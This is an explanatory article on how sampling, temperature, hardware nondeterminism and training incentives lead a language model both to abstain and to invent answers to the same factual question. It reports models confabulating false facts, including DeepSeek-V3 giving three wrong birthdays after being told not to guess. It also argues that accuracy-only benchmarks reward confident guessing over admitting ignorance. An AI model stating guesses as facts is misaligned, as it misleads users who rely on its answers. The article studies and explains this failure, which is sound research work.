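# Why one language model both abstains and fabricates when asked the same question repeatedly

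## How one prompt can produce both "I don't know" and an invented answer

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one small piece at a time. It picks each piece partly at random from those it calculates to be likely, so the same question, worded identically, can get different replies. When the question is about a fact, one reply may be "I don't know" and another may be a false answer.

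Suppose the birth date of a minor nineteenth-century bridge engineer appears only in one parish register and on perhaps two web pages. If someone asks a model for the date ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, it might answer "I don't know" three times, give six different wrong dates, and give the right date once. These counts are illustrative, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a real case in which a chatbot gave three different dates for one man's birthday, all of them wrong.

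The three "I don't know" replies are abstentions, responses that decline to answer because the model lacks the information. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly for any refusal to answer a query, including refusals on grounds of harm. It helps to separate the two, because a model that gives a safety refusal when asked how to make a nerve agent may have all the information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) of the internal components behind abstention, also distinguishes abstention, which depends on whether the model has enough information to answer, from safety refusal, which depends on whether the request is harmful. A model may decline to give a living person's birthday either because it lacks the information or to protect the person's privacy, but only the first reason should apply to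 an engineer who died long ago.

The six wrong dates are fabrications: specific, false answers that the model states as fact without an adequate basis. They are also confabulations, because they change from run to run. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use that term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off a computer's random choices). In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. In a blog post with the same title, their Oxford group, OATML, suggests testing for confabulation by asking again with a different seed and checking whether the answer changes. An error that comes back every time, such as a popular misconception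 from the training data, is not a confabulation.

The one correct date is neither a fabrication nor a confabulation. But the model may well have produced it the same way it produced the six false ones, and a user who got that run couldn't tell whether it had.

### From the prompt to the first word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt goes in as a sequence of tokens and passes through a stack of layers. At every token and every layer the network computes a hidden state, a vector of internal activations that usually has thousands of entries. For the start of the reply, the one that counts is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model multiplies that vector by a matrix and gets a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

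p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the model's operator can set. Dividing by a smaller T widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the top token, while a larger T spreads probability over more tokens.

Up to this point the procedure involves no chance. Next the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text to get logits for the following token. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, skips the draw and takes the most probable token each time.

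Every token therefore depends on the draws before it, so one draw can change everything that follows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the current British head of state. The model answers Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, but King Charles if it writes 2024. To look for such forks, the researchers went through a response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, token by token, swapping in each reasonably probable alternative and letting the model finish the text many times from there. For one trivia question, the correct answer (the actress Robin Tunney) was consistently the most common final answer until the 34th token, where nearly all the completions switched to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks.

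The first token usually determines whether a reply abstains. Nguyen and colleagues collected the openings of abstaining replies from ten open models and reduced them to a list of 17 tokens, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Unknown", "Cannot" and "I", as in "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, checking whether the model's top-scoring first token was on the list correctly showed whether the whole reply abstained. This works because the opening words limit what can follow. "I" leads naturally to "don't know", while almost nothing but a date can complete "He was born on".

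"The" is less decisive because it can begin an answer ("The answer is") or an abstention ("The surviving records do not say"). Nguyen and colleagues left it off their main list, and when they tried a longer list that included it, they also checked the first ten tokens to see whether the reply was an answer or an abstention. Even "I" can begin a guess ("I believe he was born in 1841"). The 97.6% figure also comes from greedy decoding, on benchmarks that pair answerable questions with deliberately unanswerable ones. When a model samples its reply to an obscure question that does have an answer, more replies probably diverge at the second or third token.

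*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) avoids word lists by training a simple classifier to predict the type of reply from first-token probabilities, which were recorded for about 3,000 chats. The classifier was right between 97% and 99.8% of the time across seven models. Most of the refusals were safety refusals, but prompts with missing material, such as a request to translate a sentence that the user never supplied, had first-token probabilities close to those of the refusals. This suggests that the probabilities also carry information about whether a model will decline because it has no answer. However, the categories (greetings, thanks, harmful requests, ordinary chat) are easy to tell apart, so the high accuracy is little evidence that the classifier would work on prompts where a model is evenly split between abstaining and answering.

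Most of the 2.4% of mismatches in the work of Nguyen and colleagues began like an answer and switched to abstaining midway. Other replies abstain first and then answer. Wen and colleagues describe this as partial abstention, with the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". For *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that do not exist, researchers manually reviewed 64 abstaining replies. Of these, 23 went on to make specific factual claims about related concepts, and 11 contained something false or non-existent. The number of abstentions counted in ten runs therefore depends on how such replies are classified.

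### The arithmetic with two tokens

Suppose that only two first tokens are possible: "I", which leads to an abstention, and "The", which leads to an answer. The logit of the strongest answering token minus the logit of the strongest abstaining token is what Nguyen and colleagues call the commit-abstain margin, and they measured it in all ten of their models. The abstention probability is the share of runs in which a model would abstain if one prompt were run without limit. With just two tokens it equals exp(z_I / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_I / T) and exp(z_The / T). Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_I / T) leaves

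abstention probability = 1 / (1 + exp(margin / T))

Let the margin be 1, a modest lean towards answering.

| Temperature | Abstention probability | Chance that ten runs show both behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% |
| 1 | 27% | 96% |
| 2 | 38% | 99% |

Greedy decoding never abstains here because it always picks "The", however small its lead. At temperature 1, the one-logit lead gives "The" a probability of 0.73, so the chance that all ten runs answer is 0.73 to the tenth power, or about 4%. The chance that all ten abstain is negligible. The other 96% or so is the chance of a mixture, so the model will look inconsistent to almost anyone who asks it ten times.

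When the margin is positive, raising the temperature moves the abstention probability towards 50% but never past it. A wider margin makes abstention rare. At a margin of 4 and temperature 1, the model abstains in under 2% of runs, and ten runs will include an abstention only about 17% of the time. Many systems also apply a top-p cut-off, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set share of the total probability. The common setting of 0.95 would remove the abstaining token in this example.

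Real vocabularies have more than two tokens, so the two-token simplification can mislead. If a second answering token sits half a logit behind "The", abstention at a margin of 1 falls from 27% to 19%. If instead the abstaining token has a logit of 1 and three answering tokens have a logit of 0.5 each, greedy decoding always picks the abstaining token, but at temperature 1 the three answering tokens together take about 65% of the runs.

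Once a reply has begun as an answer, the model samples the date in the same way. If its probability for the engineer's birth year is spread over thirty years, nearly every run will name a different year, and most of the answers will be confabulations. If one wrong year has almost all the probability, the runs will agree on a false date. The ten replies therefore differ both because abstaining and answering had similar probabilities at the opening and because the probability for the date was spread over many years.

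### What stays the same from run to run

The model's weights and the prompt determine everything up to the point when a token is drawn, so all the randomness enters there. Studies of confidence in animals rely on a repeated stimulus producing a slightly different internal signal each time, but a model computes the same logits whenever it gets the same input. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) therefore had to alter irrelevant details of the images they showed the model to get any variation.

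So the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in run one and run ten, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware, and so are the logits and the 27% probability. When a person says "I don't know" and then names a date, a listener reasonably supposes that they remembered something in between. When a model gives those two replies in separate runs, that is no evidence that anything inside it changed, because the same state gave both replies a substantial chance.

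The runs diverge after the first token is sampled, because the hidden state that follows "I" differs from the one that follows "The". Internal activations halfway through an abstaining reply will therefore differ from those halfway through a fabricated one, but the differences may reflect little more than the words already written. Only activations measured at the end of the prompt come before any sampling.

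All this assumes that the prompt is the same each time. A consumer chatbot may insert the current date, notes from earlier conversations or search results before the user's question. If the question is repeated within one conversation, each new prompt also includes the earlier replies. In those cases, the model's state before it answers can differ because the prompts differ.

### Models that reason before they answer

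Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before the reply proper, and for them the picture changes. The reasoning consists of sampled tokens like any others. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of such models, puts the contrast this way: the computation of a non-reasoning model can be treated as a deterministic path through one pass of the network, while a reasoning model draws from a distribution of possible trajectories. Two runs still share the same state at the end of the prompt. By the time the answer begins, the model is working from the prompt plus several hundred words that differ between the runs, and the hidden state differs with them. The abstention probability becomes an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

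P(abstain | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(abstain | prompt, r)

where r stands for one complete piece of reasoning.

Half of the possible reasoning about the engineer might reach a plausible date and end with a margin of 3, while the other half finds nothing and ends with a margin of −3. At temperature 1, the model would then abstain about 5% of the time after the first kind and about 95% of the time after the second, or 50% overall. A model without reasoning and with a margin of zero would also abstain in half its runs, so the abstention rate alone can't distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to hold the reasoning fixed and redraw only the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this for safety refusals in four open reasoning models and found that fixing the reasoning sharply reduced the variation in whether a model refused.

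In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked how the probabilities of different final answers change during a single piece of reasoning. They stopped the reasoning at successive points, sampled many continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. In one example, the answer 12 dominates early on, and then probability shifts to 18. They also identified "stochastic misses", where the correct answer is the most probable one at the end of the reasoning but the model samples a wrong one. They tested sixteen open-weight models on mathematics and science questions rather than obscure facts, and they did not study abstention, but the same mechanism applies. When a reasoning model flips between "I don't know" and a date, its state just before the answer may have differed between runs, though an earlier random draw created that difference.

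### Calibration and AUROC

Ten replies give only a rough estimate of an abstention probability. If the true value is 27%, the share of abstentions will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with ten replies and by about 4 points with a hundred. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, uses eight responses per question because it treats a single response as a noisy estimate of a model's knowledge.

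The probability that a model abstains is also different from its confidence in an answer. A model that abstains in 27% of runs isn't necessarily right in 73% of the answers it does give, and its answers about the bridge engineer are nearly always wrong. A stated or computed confidence can be taken at face value only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of correct answers. For example, about 70 of every 100 answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. Kumaran and colleagues convert the gap between two answer logits into a confidence with the same S-shaped formula as above, but choose T so that the confidence matches the observed accuracy. They fit this correction afterwards, and it doesn't affect how the model samples.

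AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks answers. For a score meant to detect false answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because correct and false answers get the same score. Halving every confidence that a well-calibrated model reports would ruin its calibration but not change its AUROC, since the answers would stay in the same order.

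## Rerunning a prompt at temperature zero and above

A language model set to temperature zero often gives different replies to the same prompt, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw and should give the same reply every time. This can happen with a commercial service or with open-source software on the user's own hardware.

### Why temperature zero still varies

The explanation starts with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Working from left to right gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while doing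 the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order of addition can vary. Thinking Machines Lab showed that when a model writes a reply, this variation doesn't come from a graphics chip's many cores finishing at unpredictable times, though engineers often assume it does. Multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on one chip gives the same result to the last bit, and the other steps don't depend on which core finishes first either.

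The variation comes from other people's requests. A server processes many prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can add up one list of numbers from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits a list among several cores and combines their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions and how the results are rounded, which shifts the logits very slightly.

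The shift usually makes no difference, because greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, the shift can swap them, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where a model might give "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. The gap between their logits is about 0.002, compared with 1 in the earlier two-token example.

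Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with each reply running to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", which are both true. Because only eight replies diverged there, nearly all the variety must have come from later near ties between possible next tokens.

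To fix this, they rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The new routines were slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds, while the new routines took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some optimisation.

Besides batching, Joshi and colleagues list differences between chips, changes in software libraries, and unannounced updates to the model behind a commercial name as sources of variation. An update can change the logits far more than rounding does, so two replies collected a month apart may come from different models. The consequences can also be more serious than they were for Feynman's birthplace. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one set of tests varied by double-digit percentages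 between runs at temperature zero.

For the question about the bridge engineer, rounding could switch a model between abstaining and answering only if the commit-abstain margin were very close to zero. The first token usually determines whether the model abstains, and the runs can't have diverged before then. A reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, so two runs at temperature zero have many more chances to diverge. A mixture of abstentions and dates at temperature zero is therefore probably more common in reasoning models, though the Feynman experiment used a non-reasoning model and didn't test abstention.

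### Measured effects of raising the temperature

Some of the most detailed measurements concern safety refusal, which is a different decision from abstention. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request five times at every temperature, with a different random seed each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests that flipped, meaning that their five replies did not all get the same label.

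| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of the flips at temperature zero were labelling errors. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, but Haiku, the judge, labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips were therefore labelling errors, and the true number is probably higher, since Haiku presumably made similar mistakes on replies that differed by a few words. Qwen gave at least two different replies to each of the other 722 requests, but only 72 of those requests flipped. So even when rounding changes the wording of a reply, it usually doesn't change whether the model abstains.

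*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and can plan a robot's movements. It paired photographs with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when the picture contains no rubber duck. A model abstained if it declined or asked for clarification. Most models rarely abstained. Among the six main models, abstention rates on 6,069 instructions ranged from 9.2% to 39.0%.

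The researchers then picked 100 instructions at random and ran each one ten times on every model. All the models varied between acting and abstaining, GPT 5.4 least and Llama 4 Maverick most. Labelling errors probably explain little of this variation, because the judge, GPT 5.4 Mini, labelled 50 replies ten times each and gave 48 of them the same label every time.

They also ran GPT 5.4 Mini itself as a robot planner at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The variance between runs rose slightly with temperature, while the overall abstention rate stayed roughly level, with a modest increase at temperature 2. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. In a separate test on 1,000 instructions, adding a description of when to abstain raised the same model's abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3%.

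### Why the average can stay level

An average can stay stable while individual runs change a lot. Suppose a test has two questions. The commit-abstain margin is 1 on the first, so the model leans towards answering, and −1 on the second, so it leans towards abstaining. If there is only one answering token and one abstaining token, the probabilities are as follows.

| Temperature | Abstention, margin 1 | Abstention, margin −1 | Average abstention |
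|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | 50% |

At temperature zero, the model responds to each question the same way in every run. At temperature 1, ten repeats of either question will almost always produce both abstentions and fabrications. The average abstention rate across the two questions does not change with temperature, because the extra abstentions on the first question cancel out the extra answers on the second.

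The cancellation is exact only because the two margins are equal and opposite. GPT 5.4 Mini abstained on about 14% of the full robot benchmark. If 14 of every 100 instructions had a margin of −5 and the other 86 had a margin of 5, the average abstention rate would be 14% at temperature 0, 14.5% at temperature 1 and 19.5% at temperature 2. That resembles what Yeke and colleagues found, but their increase at temperature 2 could have another cause. They instructed their judge to count a reply as abstaining if it contained no concrete plan, so garbled text, which becomes more common at high temperatures, could have raised the rate.

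Correctness behaves similarly. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question in a four-option general-knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures: 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 64.5% to 61.6%, and the share of questions on which at least nine of its ten answers agreed fell from 79% to 50%.

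Average accuracy was less steady in the base version of that model, which was not trained to follow instructions. It fell from 59% to 43%. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an accuracy of 80.5% at all three temperatures, and even its individual answers barely changed between runs, with 94% of questions answered consistently at temperature 1. On most questions, its leading option was presumably so much more probable than the others that sampling at temperature 1 rarely picked a different one.

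### Which commercial models still accept a temperature

Users of the leading commercial models often can't run such experiments any more. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so neither accepts a temperature. Developers can still set one for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off. When reasoning is on, OpenAI also withholds the probabilities of output tokens, which would show how close a decision was.

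Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave the temperature out, and some values cause the request to fail. The restriction already applied to Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores any temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher with an old script could therefore believe that an experiment ran at temperature zero when it did not.

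People who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own hardware can still choose any temperature. If a commercial model offers neither a temperature setting nor token probabilities, the practical way to estimate the probability that it abstains is to repeat the prompt many times at the company's chosen setting.

### Whether a low temperature prevents fabrication

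Lowering the temperature makes the model repeat whichever behaviour was already more probable, so it does not reliably remove fabrication. In the two-token example with a margin of 1, the model answers the question about the bridge engineer in 73% of runs at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature zero. Nearly all the dates it gives are wrong, so it fabricates more often at temperature zero. If the margin were −1, the model would abstain in every run at temperature zero and fabricate nothing. Over a whole set of questions, the total number of fabrications could rise or fall.

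A low temperature also makes the fabrications harder to notice. At temperature zero the model will usually give the engineer the same wrong birth date in every run. It still has no better basis for the date, but repeating the question no longer shows that the answer is arbitrary. Pinhanez and colleagues measured a similar effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which gave consistent wrong answers to 7% of questions at temperature 1 and to 22% at temperature 0.3. Its consistent answers were right 86% of the time at the higher temperature and 73% at the lower one. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer when the temperature is low.

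Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the default goal, because a single fixed reply per prompt hides how the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. Thinking Machines Lab instead treats the variation as an engineering fault that hinders reproducible research. Joshi and colleagues' objection is strong against relying on greedy decoding to judge what a model knows, but weaker against the lab's repair. If the logits are the same every time, a researcher can sample at temperature 1 with a hundred recorded seeds, see the mixture of abstentions and dates, and reproduce any of those replies exactly.

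## Three wrong birthdays: why training leaves models guessing

Random sampling explains how one prompt can produce both an abstention and an invented date, but training explains why a model that lacks the information gives invented dates so much probability. The best-known account of this effect of training opens with the birthday case mentioned earlier. On 11 May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt told the model to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

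Three attempts are too few to show how often the model abstains. A model that abstains in 27% of runs still answers three times in a row 39% of the time. But this model did confabulate three dates after it was explicitly told not to guess.

In a September 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and three colleagues argue that the earliest stage of training makes a model produce false facts, and that the way developers grade models then discourages "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

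### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Training reduces the model's loss, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the real next token). The model keeps this loss low by matching the frequencies in the text. If it has to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" and has never seen the date, it does best by giving each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but a date drawn from them will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

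Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn from the same source will be new. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The number of facts that appear once therefore indicates how much is missing, though the model may well remember many of those facts.

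The theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, the second term is about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5 points, so a well-calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 90 points, too large for the theorem to give a useful bound.

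The proof uses a language model to judge whether a statement is valid by checking whether the model gives the statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge, again with small corrections. A model can learn correct spelling from its regular patterns, but no pattern distinguishes a stranger's true birthday from other dates.

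The theory explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It explains invented citations less well, because books and articles also tend to be mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so they expect real models to do worse. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia lacked.

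The newer theory allows the training text to contain abstentions. If 30% of the questions about an obscure birthday in that text are followed by "nobody knows," a model that matches the text will abstain 30% of the time and give various dates the other 70%. The model can therefore both abstain and confabulate before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, ought to remove this guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring rewards it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess that might be right, even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance, has a higher expected score than an abstention.

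*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

Benchmarks usually influence a model indirectly, because developers choose data, algorithms and model versions partly by benchmark scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct influence. Many developers train models with a reward model, a second network trained on human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

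OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

For the *Nature* paper, the researchers ran a similar comparison, then told both models to make their best guess every time. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it gave when it was allowed to abstain, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

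### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. A benchmark picks a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

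This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. Under accuracy-only grading, it would average +0.6 by answering.

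| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score of a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −8.97 |

A 1-point penalty would reverse the ranking of OpenAI's two models. GPT-5-thinking-mini would lose 4 points per 100 questions, and o4-mini would lose 51.

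The *Nature* paper also tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a fix for fabrication, which was to generate two replies and abstain unless they agreed. The fix reduced errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also reduced accuracy, which for GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point and the grading applied it, the fix raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

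### Why training leaves a mixture

An ideal test-taker would answer a question in every run if its confidence was above t and abstain in every run if it was below. OpenAI's figures don't show whether GPT-5-thinking-mini does this, because the average abstention rate can be the same whether or not the runs on each question agree. There are good reasons to expect that, on at least some questions, the model answers in some runs and abstains in others.

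One is that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, reproduces the frequencies of its labels. Suppose 100 training questions about obscure birthdays look alike to the model, and the example reply is "I don't know" for 30 of them and a date for 70. If a is the model's abstention probability, its average loss on that choice is

−0.3 log(a) − 0.7 log(1 − a)

which is lowest when a = 0.3. The model learns to abstain in 30% of runs on each question. It could learn a sharp cutoff only if it could tell the two groups of questions apart.

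Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to teach a cutoff to OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. The model was trained on labels to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt, either 0.5 or 0.9. On held-out questions, the share it answered was close to the share marked for answering in the labels. But it had not learned the rule, because at a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered only 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Moon used greedy decoding, so these figures describe differences between questions, not between runs, but they show that training on labels with a sharp cutoff may not teach a model to apply that cutoff.

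Reinforcement learning can preserve a mixture too. Here the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for each. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a proof that the best solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the result for abstaining by the result for answering gives

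new odds of abstaining = old odds × exp((reward for abstaining − reward for answering)/β)

The proof doesn't cover abstention, so applying it here is an inference. This application treats "answer" as a single option whose reward is the average reward for answering. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula with average rewards.

If a model initially abstains in 27% of runs, its odds of abstaining are 0.37 to 1. On a question it answers correctly 60% of the time, accuracy-only grading gives 0 for abstaining and an average of 0.6 for answering. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of abstaining by exp(−0.6/0.5), or 0.30, which lowers them to 0.11 and the abstention rate to 10%. With the 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the average reward for answering is −0.6, so the multiplier is 3.3 and the abstention rate rises to 55%.

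| Chance that an answer is right | Grading | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | accuracy only | 27% | 10% |
| 60% | 3-point penalty | 27% | 55% |
| 1 in 365 | accuracy only | 27% | 27% |
| 1 in 365 | 3-point penalty | 27% | 99% |

The third row is the closest to the birthday test. When the model has almost no chance of being right, accuracy-only grading gives nearly the same reward for abstaining and for fabricating, so training does little to change the model's initial mix of the two. This leaves a gap in the incentive account, because the reward for guessing is weakest on the questions where a guess is hopeless. If accuracy-only grading makes models guess strangers' birthdays more often, the habit probably carries over from questions where guesses often succeed.

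A smaller β makes the model's choice between answering and abstaining more consistent. At β = 0.1, the model in the first two rows would abstain in about 0.1% of runs under accuracy-only grading and in about 99% under the penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward without a drift penalty pushes a model towards a single outcome, though most practical methods include one. The formula also describes the end point of training, and a developer may stop well before then. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a gradual boundary in GPT-4o, which was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

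### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that models guess in any meaningful sense. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, must continue the text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true, so "I don't know" is just another pattern it has learned. On this view, better grading can't remove fabrication. That requires an outside system that checks claims against a store of facts.

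OpenAI's paper gives a simple counterexample to the general claim that fabrication is inevitable. A program that answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never fabricate. This proves that such a system is possible, but not that training will produce one. The rerun of GPT-5-mini is better evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov, because a model with no usable information about which answers it had could hardly have abstained so selectively. They are right that an abstention is made of ordinary tokens, but the probability of those tokens can still depend on whether the model has the answer.

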